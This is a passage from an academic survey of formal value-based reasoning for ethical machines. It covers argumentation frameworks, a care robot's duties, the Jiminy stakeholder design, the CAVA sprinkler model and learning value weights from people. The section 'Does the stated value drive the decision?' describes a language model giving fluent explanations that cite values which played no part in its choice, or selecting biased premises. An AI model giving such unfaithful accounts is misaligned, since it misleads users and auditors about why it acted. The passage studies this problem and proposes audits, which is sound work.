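
The cigarette example compares the smoker's 3 with the partner's 2, which the original framework never does. In a VBF, the program compares a weight only with the same agent's limit for the same value, so each agent can use the scale in its own way. Suppose the partner uses higher numbers for everything and gives autonomy a weight of 4 and a limit of 4. The premise still passes the filter, but the argument for telling now wins. To prevent this, a 3 has to mean the same thing for every agent and every value, and the framework has no way to ensure this.

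The weights are also hard to reconcile with the requirement that reasons be generic. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues meet this requirement by basing reasons on values, which anyone can appeal to. But the strength of each reason depends on how the particular person sees the matter. A smoker who is easily embarrassed could stop the robot from telling, while a less easily embarrassed smoker in the same position might fail to.

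Scanlon's test also applies to principles for general use, whereas the program evaluates a single act. It has no formula for a principle such as "a household robot never passes on one resident's secrets to another", so it cannot test whether anyone could reasonably reject that principle. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their ranking of arguments and reasonable rejection is still informal.

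As in Scanlon's theory, the number of people on each side makes no difference. If ten relatives each had a reason of weight 2 for learning about the cigarette, the smoker's single reason of weight 3 would still win. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objects to this restriction in Scanlon's theory, partly because it could require giving everyone an equal chance of rescue even when that means saving fewer lives. The program handles such a case no better, because if one person and five others all have equally strong reasons to be saved, the arguments defeat one another and the program reaches no verdict.

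### Should people have to state their values?

Wyner and Zurek treat values as private filters that shape an agent's arguments without appearing in them. According to Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, this is because people rarely state their values directly in conversation. Wallner and colleagues add that we often don't know which values lie behind someone's argument. In their model, two agents with different weights and limits can end up with identical premises, so an observer cannot infer the values from the premises.

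Marcos-Vidal and colleagues need the values stated because their method decides between people by comparing each person's reasons. A robot cannot weigh the smoker's privacy against the partner's autonomy if neither appears in the arguments.

Much of this disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. Wyner and Zurek want to describe how people such as judges argue, and a model in which every judge announced a weight for responsibility would describe them badly. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues want a machine that can justify its decision to the people it affects. Hidden filters suit that purpose poorly because the partner could not find out which value had counted against telling, or challenge it.

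The two approaches are also more similar in practice than in theory. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights, or that the system would infer them from context, so the smoker would never have to state a weight such as "privacy, 3". The values would be explicit in the program's arguments even though nobody had stated them aloud.

The cigarette example shows another difficulty with stating reasons. If the robot tells the partner that someone's privacy outweighs the partner's autonomy, the partner learns that there is a secret. A robot might therefore need explicit reasons that it can show to an auditor or the smoker, but not to everyone affected.

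Neither framework makes values fully first-class. Morgan and Wyner's review counts threshold filters as explicit representations, and the designer of a VBF does have to list the values. But the agents' arguments contain no term for them, so Owen cannot argue that Ruth's limit for privacy is too high. In the contractualist framework, a premise names a value, but the weights and limits remain outside the language. The partner can argue from autonomy, but cannot argue that a single cigarette deserves a privacy weight of 1 instead of 3.

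### Misstated weights

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list several limits of their framework. It reaches its verdict in one step, without letting people reply to each other or revise their positions. It judges one action at a time, so it would treat the hundredth secret cigarette like the first. It also uses only the values it is given and cannot detect when a situation raises a new one.

They also admit that people could manipulate the result by misstating their weights. The partner could turn a defeat into a deadlock by reporting a weight of 3 for autonomy instead of 2, and could win by reporting 4 if the scale went that high. If everyone learned to report the highest number, every conflict would end in deadlock.

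Keeping the values private would not remove this temptation. When a group accepts only what appears in every agent's extension, any agent can block a conclusion by setting a limit high enough to filter it out. The owner of the self-driving car could use such a limit to veto swerving, and the others could not check whether the owner had set it sincerely.

A designer could instead attach weights to positions, so that everyone whose secret is at stake gets the same weight for privacy. This would remove the reward for exaggerating, and would fit Scanlon's demand for generic reasons better than personal weights do. It would ignore differences between people, since some smokers would not mind if their partners knew, but the framework already allows those smokers to consent.

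## Why would a machine need explicit values to act ethically?

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished several kinds of ethical machine. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves well because its designers left it no way to behave badly, like a pill dispenser that opens only once a day. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and reasons with them, as a care robot does if it weighs a patient's health against the patient's refusal to take a pill.

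An explicit agent can reason with norms alone, without values. For example, a program can represent and apply the rule "never give a second dose within 24 hours" without any term for health. To show that a machine also needs values, one has to show that norms are not enough.

### When a machine should break a rule

Designers often enforce a norm by removing the forbidden action from the machine's options. Bollards at a park gate enforce a ban on vehicles in the same way. If someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park, the bollards keep the ambulance out, even though their purpose is to keep people in the park safe.

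Adding an exception for ambulances would not be enough, because the next emergency may call for a fire engine or a passing doctor's car, and nobody can list every exception in advance. Supporters of value-based reasoning conclude that a machine in the open world must sometimes break a norm, and that it can tell when to do so only if it knows which values the norm serves. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, agrees that an ethical agent must be able to consider breaking norms, which a machine that has only permitted moves cannot do.

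The British rule that drivers keep to the left serves both safety and progress. Suppose a driver comes up behind a van that blocks the lane. The driver can keep going, slow down, stop, change lanes or mount the pavement. An oncoming driver has the same five options, which makes 25 combinations, but a few outcomes cover most of them:

| The driver's action | If a car is coming | If the road is clear |
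|---|---|---|
| Keep going or slow down | hits the van | hits the van |
| Stop | safe, but no progress | safe, but no progress |
| Change lanes | may cause a head-on collision | safe, and makes progress |
| Mount the pavement | may hit pedestrians | may hit pedestrians |

A driver who ranks safety above progress stops behind the van if a car is coming. If the road is clear, the driver breaks the rule and changes lanes, because this promotes progress and endangers nobody. Mounting the pavement would also get the driver past the van, but it would put pedestrians at risk. The driver can therefore use the ranking to decide both whether to break the rule and how.

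A reckless driver with the opposite ranking would pull out and hope the oncoming car stops. Letting a machine break rules for the sake of its values is therefore dangerous if it ranks those values badly.

Bench-Capon points out that norms also make behaviour predictable. Without them, each driver would have to work out what every other driver values. Bench-Capon borrows a compromise from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who treated moral principles as summaries of earlier reasoning. These summaries save time in ordinary cases, and people return to first principles when a case is unfamiliar or critical. A machine built this way would need a way to recognise unfamiliar cases, or it would follow the ordinary rule when it should reason from first principles.

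Values don't remove the need for foresight either. The program still has to predict the results of each action, and if its model of the park doesn't include medical emergencies, it will find no argument for letting the ambulance in. Someone who cannot foresee every exception to a rule may also miss facts that matter to a value. But foreseeing those facts is easier, because one fact, such as "this person will die without treatment", can be relevant to many rules.

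### Three ways to build an ethical agent

Bench-Capon compares designs based on three traditions in ethics. A consequentialist judges an action by its results, a deontologist by whether it follows rules, and a virtue ethicist by what a person of good character would do. Designers work from these theories, but the agents themselves only have to behave in ways that we would call ethical in a person.

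The test case comes from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent either works or plays. A worker has enough food for the winter and a surplus for feasting, while a player has none and must ask a worker for some. If the worker refuses, the player dies.

Like a chess program, a consequentialist agent needs a model of what actions do, a way to search it, and a function that scores the outcomes. By searching, it can discover that if everyone plays, everyone starves. But it will conclude that it should work only if its scoring function ranks life above pleasure, and Bench-Capon finds nothing in the consequences themselves that requires this ranking. Achilles, for example, chose a short and glorious life. Bench-Capon therefore turns to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food comes before self-fulfilment.

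A deontological agent is the simplest to build. The designer deletes the option of playing in summer and, to deter players, the option of feeding them in winter. The agent then has no values, and may not even have a record of its rules.

Bench-Capon found few if any working agents based on virtue ethics, so he proposes a design that uses the transition systems and value-based frameworks described earlier. The designer gives the agent a ranking of values that is free of vices. For example, an agent is selfish if it puts its own less basic needs above someone else's more basic ones, and altruistic if it does the reverse.

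| Design | Where the values are | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | inside the scoring function | large but well-defined problems |
| Deontological | in the designer's reasons for the rules | small systems in which the designer can foresee every situation |
| Virtue-based | in the agent's own arguments | ill-defined situations in which agents learn from one another |

The three designs also differ over whether a worker should feed a player. Feeding the player saves a life, but simulations that Bench-Capon cites suggest that norms collapse if nobody punishes violators. The virtue-based agent can treat this as a choice between justice and mercy. If it ranks justice higher, it refuses, like the ant in the fable. A society that also values mercy might adopt a norm that workers must grant a player's first request and no others.

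If the grasshopper has a gun but the ant's model contains no guns, a consequentialist ant refuses to share its food and gets shot. A rule-following ant also refuses and gets shot, even though it has followed its rules correctly. The virtue-based ant can accept the grasshopper's new argument that refusing will get the ant killed, and weigh it like any other. This advantage comes more from argumentation than from values, since a consequentialist agent could also add the gun to its model if it could take in what the grasshopper says. The grasshopper may be lying, so the ant first has to decide what to believe.

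Explicit values are more clearly useful when an agent has to defend what it did. Bench-Capon describes a chess player who can either force a draw or play a move that loses unless the opponent makes a mistake. The player takes the draw, although the team needed a win. A consequentialist program could defend that choice only by producing its model, its scoring function and its search method. In the value-based program, the team's need for a win is an argument against the draw. If the program rejected that argument because it ranks its own record above the team, anyone can see that the choice was selfish.

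The virtue-based design is closer to the consequentialist one than their names suggest. Bench-Capon concedes that it also evaluates consequences, but with explicit criteria. For a machine, then, the important difference is whether its values are implicit in a function or can be stated in its arguments.

### A care robot with seven duties

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson helped develop a robot that looks after an elderly person. It senses ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication, and chooses among six actions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the robot's reasoning in a formal language and adds argumentation so that the robot can justify its choices.

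The robot's values are seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, do the patient good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect autonomy, and prevent long periods of immobility. A program derived a decision tree from an ethicist's examples, and the tree scores each action under each duty. A score of 2 means the action strongly satisfies the duty, and −2 means it seriously violates it.

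Suppose it is time for the patient's medication. The robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. These are the scores for the four duties that matter most here:

| Action | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
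| Go and wait for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Approach an inactive patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

To compare two actions, the robot subtracts one row from the other and checks the differences against a *principle* with ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty. The first action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. According to one clause, for example, an action is preferable if it is

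- at least 1 point better at avoiding harm,
- at most 1 point worse at honouring commitments,
- at most 2 points worse at doing good, and
- no worse at preventing immobility.

The clause allows any difference in the other three duties. Warning the patient is better than charging by 2 points on avoiding harm and equal on the other duties in the list, so warning is preferable.

The principle is learned from cases in which ethicists agree about which of two actions is better. A learning program starts with minimums so low that every comparison passes. It then raises some of them until every comparison that favors the worse action fails, while every comparison that favors the better action still passes. The designers did not use a weighted sum or a fixed ranking because they doubted that duties have constant weights. Separate clauses allow a duty to be decisive in one combination and minor in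 another.

Liao and colleagues translate all this into assumption-based argumentation, which Baldi and colleagues also use. The argument for each action assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable. If a clause favours one action over another, the program can use the clause and the favoured action's consequences to attack that assumption for the other action. Reminding and approaching the patient satisfy no duty, so the program builds no argument for them. It builds four arguments and six attacks for the remaining actions. Nothing attacks the argument for warning the patient, so the robot gives the warning.

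The robot can explain its choice by citing the scores and the clauses, but a correct clause may be a poor explanation. Warning and notifying the overseer differ only in autonomy, which warning damages less. Yet Liao and colleagues explain why warning is better by citing a clause that doesn't require any advantage in autonomy, even though another clause in the same principle requires one and also favours warning. A patient who asked why the robot hadn't called the overseer would learn more from that other clause.

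The program reasons about facts separately. In one example, the sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and faulty. The inference from "fully charged" to "not low" holds only for a normal battery, so the program concludes that the battery is low. Charging then scores 2 for readiness instead of 1. This changes one comparison between actions under the definitions Liao and colleagues give, although they state that the comparisons stay the same. One clause now favours charging over waiting for a task, while another favours waiting. The robot still gives the warning, which beats both.

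People cannot dispute the scores in the same way. According to the table, the robot does the patient some good by going off to wait for a task, which is puzzling when the patient has just refused medication. But the program can reject an action's consequences only because another action's are better, and it has no argument for the claim that an action does the patient no good.

### Jiminy and its stakeholders

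The care robot gets its standards from ethicists. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a design that combines the views of everyone with a stake in a machine's behaviour. They name it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder supplies a set of norms in advance because, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes, a machine may have to decide in real time and so cannot wait for their opinions.

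In the main example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal where the family lives. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Each norm has one or more values attached, and the norms produce three arguments about the police:

| Stakeholder | Argument | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Family | The home should tell the parents, and so should not tell the police. | health, responsibility, autonomy |
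| Manufacturer | The home should serve its customers, and so should not report them. | good to consumers, privacy |
| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana breaks the law, so the home should tell the police. | health, legality |

The teenager adds that smoking for medical purposes does not count as illegal, but the home's observations defeat this argument.

The program first ignores the values and finds two preferred extensions, one that supports telling the police and one that opposes it. It then compares the values in each. In the example, the values rank from highest to lowest as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Under one method, called *democratic*, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it has one that ranks equally or higher. The home therefore calls the police, because legality outranks every value on the other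 side.

With a complete ranking, the democratic method compares only the best value in each set, so the other side's five values do not affect the comparison with legality. Under a second method, called *elitist*, a set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other. The two sets then tie, because both contain health, the lowest value. The home's decision to call the police therefore depends on a technical choice that few families would know about.

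Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer rank the values, since the stakeholders may not agree on a ranking. They also ask who would buy a device that reported every offence. Their example is a smart speaker that records its users and picks up signs of a serious danger to society. The manufacturer is registered in Norway. The program looks for a recommendation in up to four steps:

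| Step | What the program considers | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each stakeholder separately | The law requires compliance, the user wants privacy, and the manufacturer wants to collect data without permission. |
| 2 | everyone's arguments together | Either protect privacy, or collect data and report the danger. |
| 3 | everyone's norms together | Three conflicting sets of obligations. |
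| 4 | rules about which stakeholder has priority | Obey the law, comply with data protection rules and report the danger. |

The third step can produce arguments that no stakeholder could build alone. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway does business there, and under one of the law's norms, companies doing business there must comply with European data protection rules. Together, these norms imply that the manufacturer must comply. In this case, the new argument makes the conflict worse. In a variant, the law permits such companies not to protect privacy. Permissions override obligations in this system, so the conflict disappears, and the speaker obeys the law and reports the danger.

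The fourth step uses three rules. If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If it finds a danger, the law also outranks the user. If it finds no danger, the user outranks the law, so the speaker would protect the user's privacy.

The later version of Jiminy is evidence against the claim that a machine needs explicit values, because it decides using only norms and a ranking of stakeholders. But as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, the stakeholders have to predict which situations will be ethically sensitive, which brings back the problem of the park gate. The ranking also includes no reasons. The law presumably outranks the user in a dangerous situation because lives are at stake, but the program doesn't represent this reason, so it cannot look for a way to save those lives that also protects the user's privacy, such as an anonymous warning.

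### Priorities written in prose

Most AI agents now run on language models, which developers train on people's preferences and written codes of conduct rather than on tables of duties. These models don't fit neatly into Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A model can discuss privacy at length, which makes it look explicit, but its training also gives it tendencies that nobody has written down.

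A written code can contain the same priorities as a formal system. "If lives are in danger, the law comes before the user's wishes" could be a sentence in a code or one of Jiminy's rules. Jiminy applies the rule whenever its conditions hold, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In a language model, the sentence makes certain behaviour more likely, through training or because the model reads it before it answers. No program looks up the priority in a separate step and derives the decision from it.

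Language models have an important advantage in unforeseen situations. The care robot can consider only ten facts, and the ant cannot reason about a gun missing from its model. A language model that reads a plain description of the heart attack in the park can suggest letting the ambulance in, even if its developers never considered parks.

The argument about breaking rules also applies to written codes. A code that bans vehicles from the park "to keep visitors safe" gives a machine a better basis for handling an ambulance than one that only states the ban. This supports telling a machine what its rules are for, but it doesn't show that the explanation has to be in logic. The case for logic depends more on whether people can check how the machine got from its values to its decision.

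### Reasoning together with a language model

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, propose to combine the two approaches. They start from a suggestion by Stuart Russell and colleagues that a machine should remain uncertain about what people value and keep learning by observing and asking. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the machine to ask through an *inquiry dialogue*, in which a person and a language model build and test arguments together.

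In one example, a personal assistant offers its user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami, and the user prefers Miami. When the assistant asks why, the user replies that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. Knowing the reason, the assistant can take labour practices into account the next time it plans a trip or recommends a product.

The dialogues use argument schemes and critical questions like those of Atkinson and colleagues. The holiday proposals follow the scheme for practical reasoning, and the user's objection answers the critical question of whether an action demotes another value. The objection is also an argument from expert opinion, which has its own critical questions. If the user had mentioned unethical practices without citing a source, the assistant could have asked for evidence, and the objection would not have counted until the user gave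 some.

The second example is about abortion. A person proposes to make it illegal because it ends a life, and the model's questions bring out the unstated premise that all humans have a right to life. The model's counterargument is a woman's right to choose. The person replies that the right to life takes precedence, and the next question is why. Until the person gives a reason, the original proposal is no longer established. Another question might be about the death penalty. If the person supports it, they have contradicted themselves, and may want to restrict the right to life to people who have not killed.

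Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues intend the model to explore the question without persuading the person of a particular answer, but this is hard to do. Later in the example, the model cites studies showing that the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries. Even if every study is sound, a model that chooses which objections and evidence to raise can steer the conversation without stating a view.

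Formal research has concentrated on persuasion, where each side defends its own arguments. In an inquiry, two participants may supply different premises of the same argument and may attack their own arguments if they find a flaw. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want a guarantee that a dialogue establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from the participants' combined beliefs. Researchers had such results for some dialogues with unstated premises, but not yet for inquiries that also include arguments about preferences and values.

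A language model would have to recognise which scheme an argument follows and which critical question a reply answers. In early tests from 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found that models could often name the scheme and explain their choice, but confused similar schemes, as human annotators also do. The models were worse at identifying the critical question. These results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

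### Does the stated value drive the decision?

The proposed guarantee assumes that the participants are honest and put forward everything relevant, which Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider reasonable because the participants are cooperating. But a language model might recommend Miami because its training data contains more about Florida, then mention labour practices when asked why. The explanation would be fluent and cite an admirable value, but that value would have played no part in the choice. Turpin and colleagues, whose work Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite, found that language models' step-by-step explanations can be unfaithful in this way.

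An argumentation system avoids the problem if the machine chooses its action directly from the accepted arguments. The stated value is then part of the calculation, and anyone can test its effect by removing it and rerunning the program. In the smart home example, legality's position in the ranking affects the decision, because ranking privacy above legality would stop the home from calling the police under the democratic method.

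The care robot is a less direct case because it chooses an action by sorting its options with the learned principle, then uses argumentation to justify the choice. The justification could fail to match the choice, so Liao, Anderson and Anderson prove that an action is one of the robot's possible choices exactly when at least one extension supports it. However, their proof assumes that the action at the top of the sorted list is at least as good as every other action, which the principle does not guarantee.

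Suppose three actions do the patient equal good and differ only in readiness, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. One clause tolerates a loss of 1 point of readiness, so the first action passes when compared with the second, and the second passes when compared with the third. A sorting program that checks only neighbouring actions could put the first action at the top. But the third action beats the first and the first cannot beat the third, so the argumentation system would reject the action that the robot performs. A designer can prevent this by having the robot act on the accepted arguments instead of the sorted list.

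Even then, the score for "doing good" may not measure what is good for the patient. If it doesn't, the robot will still act on the score and cite "doing good" as its reason, though the action may not help the patient.

The original objection also applies if a language model supplies the premises. A model biased towards Miami could report the labour practices in Dubai and omit those in Florida, much as people in Zurek and Wyner's account of motivated reasoning select the facts that suit them. The argumentation system would then correctly derive Miami from biased premises. An auditor could detect this by swapping the two cities' labour records and checking whether the model still reports both accurately.

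## Where would the values and their meanings come from?

The care robot acts on its score for "doing good" whether or not that score measures what is good for the patient. Every formal system with values has this problem. A symbol called *fairness* has no effect until someone specifies which facts count as fair. Someone has to decide which values the system contains, what each one means in practice, and how much each one matters.

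### Schwartz's ten values

Many researchers take their list of values, or at least their idea of what a value is, from Schwartz, who combined theory with surveys in 20 countries and arrived at ten basic types:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (personal success), power (status and control) |
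| Conservation | security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint and obedience), tradition (respect for custom) |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (care for people close to us), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) |

Schwartz arranges the ten value types in a circle, where neighbours tend to support each other and opposites tend to conflict. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of power and achievement, which may conflict with benevolence and universalism. In Schwartz's survey, people rate specific values such as equality or pleasure from −1 (opposed to what they value) to 7 (of supreme importance). The importance of a type is the average rating of its specific values.

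The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* explains why this theory attracts people who build formal models. The theory's definition of a value is standard in the social sciences. Its ten types of value appear to cover any reason people give for their behaviour. The meanings of the types and the conflicts between them are also largely the same across cultures. Tzeng and Dignum caution, however, that the theory may exaggerate how universal values are.

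Formal models usually contain only two or three values, so they lose much of what makes the theory attractive. A model of Hal's case that contains only life and property can't represent Carla's complaint that he should have asked her first, which concerns her right to decide for herself. Such a model also loses the relations between values that the circle describes. Someone who rates power very highly probably rates universalism lower, but a program that includes only power and security can't infer this or warn the user that a plan to gain power may work against universalism.

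Including all ten of Schwartz's values would not settle what they mean in practice because, as Tzeng and Dignum point out, they are too abstract to connect directly to behaviour. For example, a program cannot determine from "universalism" alone whether to switch on a sprinkler.

### What counts as fair in a help app

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, break each value down into more specific ones until they reach properties that a program can check. Their main example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help, such as lending chairs for a party. For a community of single parents, fairness meant balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. In a second community, volunteers supported older people who were supposed to feel free to ask for help, so fairness instead meant dividing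 the work evenly among the volunteers.

Osman and d'Inverno represent these meanings in a *value taxonomy*, V = (N, E, I):

- N is a set of nodes. Some are labels, such as *fairness* or *reciprocity*, and others are properties that a program can check.
- E is a set of links from more general nodes to more specific ones. The links never form a circle, and properties appear only at the bottom.
- I gives nodes a number for their importance, for example from −1 (opposed) to 1 (most important). It can leave some nodes without a number.

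The importance of a general node has to be an average of the importance of the nodes directly below it. This lets a program fill in many missing numbers, but it also means that adding a new meaning to a value can lower the value's importance even when nobody has come to care less about it. For example, if dividing work evenly has importance 0.9 and is the only meaning of fair treatment, fair treatment also has importance 0.9. Adding a second meaning with importance 0.1 reduces this to 0.5.

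To measure how well a community lives up to a value, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the community satisfies it, then averages the results:

alignment = (1/n) · Σ importance(p) · satisfaction(p)

Here n is the number of properties. In one example, give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, so scores are hard to compare between communities with different priorities.

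The properties are easy to get wrong. Osman and d'Inverno define balanced give and take as a ratio of requests to offers greater than 1, with more points for a higher ratio. Under this formula, a member who asks for help ten times and offers it once scores well on fairness, while a member who does the opposite scores badly. The single parents wanted the reverse. Inverting the ratio would fix the error, which readers can find because the definition is explicit.

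Even a correct formula may need revision. If the app counted only the times a member helped someone, members whose offers nobody accepted would lose the right to ask for help. Osman and d'Inverno describe how a community could respond by counting offers instead. The members can discuss such changes, but an engineer has to write the property.

### CAVA and the garden sprinkler

Osman and d'Inverno's formula scores behaviour but does not produce arguments. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hierarchy to generate arguments about what to do. It builds on van der Weide and colleagues' idea that each value ranks outcomes, and adds contexts that can change the hierarchy. Its example is a smart sprinkler that should keep a garden watered without wasting water.

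A CAVA model has seven parts, M = {V, F, O, I, P, 𝓕, 𝓞}:

| Part | What it contains | In the sprinkler example |
|---|---|---|
| V, values | abstract standards that nobody can measure directly | functioning, conservation and a "root value" |
| F, features | facts that the system can observe | whether the garden is watered; how much water the sprinkler uses |
| O, options | the available choices | activate; do not activate |
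| I, influences | links from features to values and from values to more abstract values | watering influences functioning; water use influences conservation; both values influence the root |
| P, perspectives | rankings of feature states, features or values | watered above not watered; no water use above some; functioning above conservation |
| 𝓕 | the possible states of each feature | watered or not watered; some or none |
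| 𝓞 | the state of each feature that results from each option | activating gives "watered" and "some"; not activating gives "not watered" and "none" |

The influences can't form a circle, and a value may have either features or other values influencing it, but not both. Every chain of influences ends at the root value, which can stand for one ultimate value, such as utility, or group several values that nobody can rank.

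An argument consists of an option, a feature and a chain of influences that connects the feature to the root. The sprinkler has four arguments:

- A1: activate, judged by whether the garden is watered, which matters for functioning.
- A2: do not activate, judged by the same feature and value.
- A3: activate, judged by water use, which matters for conservation.
- A4: do not activate, judged by water use and conservation.

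One argument attacks another if their chains meet at a value that has a perspective, and that perspective doesn't favour the argument under attack. If the chains share several values, the program starts with the most concrete one, and the attack fails at the first value whose perspective favours its target. An argument is *acceptable* if it attacks every argument that attacks it; other arguments can't defend it, as they can in Dung's framework.

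In normal weather, A1 defeats A2 because a watered garden is better for functioning than a dry one. A4 defeats A3 because using no water is better for conservation than using some. The chains of A1 and A4 meet only at the root, which ranks functioning above conservation, so A1 attacks A4 but not the reverse. Only A1 is acceptable, so the sprinkler comes on.

A *context* is a pair (Δ, R). R lists the conditions under which the context applies, and Δ lists what it adds to the model and what it removes. The context for rain adds the fact that the garden gets watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and removes the ranking of functioning above conservation. McKinlay and colleagues do not reverse the ranking in their example, but a designer could add a drought context that puts conservation first:

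| Context | What changes | Acceptable arguments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | nothing | A1 | activate |
| Rain | the garden is watered either way; the two values are unranked | A1, A2, A4 | do not activate |
| Drought | conservation ranks above functioning | A4 | do not activate |

When it rains, activating and not activating each have an acceptable argument. McKinlay and colleagues break the tie by checking whether one option does as well as the other on every value. Not activating passes this test because A2 matches A1 on functioning and A4 is acceptable on conservation. A3, the conservation argument for activating, fails, so activating does not pass.

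When two contexts conflict, the more specific one takes priority, meaning the one that has all the other's conditions and at least one more. The default has no conditions, so rain and drought both override it. Suppose the designer adds a heatwave context in which functioning ranks first. In a drought with a heatwave, the two contexts give opposite rankings and neither is more specific, so the rules can't combine them. Someone has to foresee this combination and decide what should happen.

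The sprinkler can explain its decision by citing the whole chain from water use to conservation. However, the gardener can't use an argument to dispute a link in that chain, just as agents could not dispute the promotion function in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition systems. If the gardener thinks a brown lawn is functioning well, someone has to edit the model to reflect that.

### Learning meanings and weights from people

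Writing definitions by hand takes time and is easy to get wrong, as the slip in the fairness formula shows. A program could instead learn them from examples, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People supply the names of the values, and the program learns what each name means and then how much weight each person gives it.

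For the meanings, people compare pairs of options under one value at a time. They might say which of two car journeys is more sustainable, and by how much. The program looks for a function A that scores every journey for sustainability and fits these comparisons. If *a* and *b* are two journeys, the strength of the preference for *a* should be

y = exp A(a) / (exp A(a) + exp A(b)).

A result of 0.5 means that the journeys are equally sustainable, and a result near 1 means that *a* is much more so.

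For the weights, the program watches which journeys a person takes and looks for the weights that would produce this behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower, because it saves so much fuel. An observer who assumed that the more important value always decides would wrongly conclude that this driver cares more about saving fuel than saving time.

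Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, whose true values they knew because they had written them. Simulated firefighters valued professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives even at great risk. From 10,000 comparisons for each value, the program learned meanings that predicted the right preference in more than 98 per cent of new pairs. It also recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002. Recovering the weights was easier than it would be in real life, because the program had each agent's complete strategy and not just a sample of its behaviour.

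The second test used drivers on a map of Shanghai who valued sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the three meanings almost perfectly, but it got some of the weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still reproduced the driver's routes because fast roads in this model also save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time chooses much the same routes as one who wants to save both time and fuel.

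The same difficulty arose when Ruth and Owen both preferred the night visit for different reasons. The mistaken weights do no harm as long as faster routes also use less fuel. If the city builds a road where driving is fast but uses a lot of fuel, the program may recommend the wrong route, and it will explain its advice by citing a concern for sustainability that the driver does not have.

### What Swiss train passengers value

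Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied a related method to data from 388 train passengers in Switzerland, who had each made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The method sorts people into groups and learns one set of weights for each group, because an average over a whole society may represent nobody in it.

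The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined the first two by travel time and cost. One route counted as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If it was better in one respect and worse in the other, they left the program free to decide. With three groups, the results were as follows:

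| Group | Passengers | Main weights | Share of choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | about 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | about 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups fit information that the program had not used. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but 9 per cent of all passengers. People on shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost group but 8 per cent of all passengers. This is good evidence that the groups reflect a real difference, although that difference may have more to do with the purpose of the trip than with lasting values, since the same person may choose the fastest train to a work meeting and the cheapest one for a shopping trip.

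The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers' own measure, which scores groups on how distinct they are from one another and how well they fit their members, was highest for two groups. The researchers preferred three because two groups matched the choices barely better than one.

We learn less from the study about what values mean to passengers. The researchers used their own definitions to determine which route was more comfortable, without asking passengers, and the program learned to reproduce those comparisons.

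### Does learning bring back the old problem?

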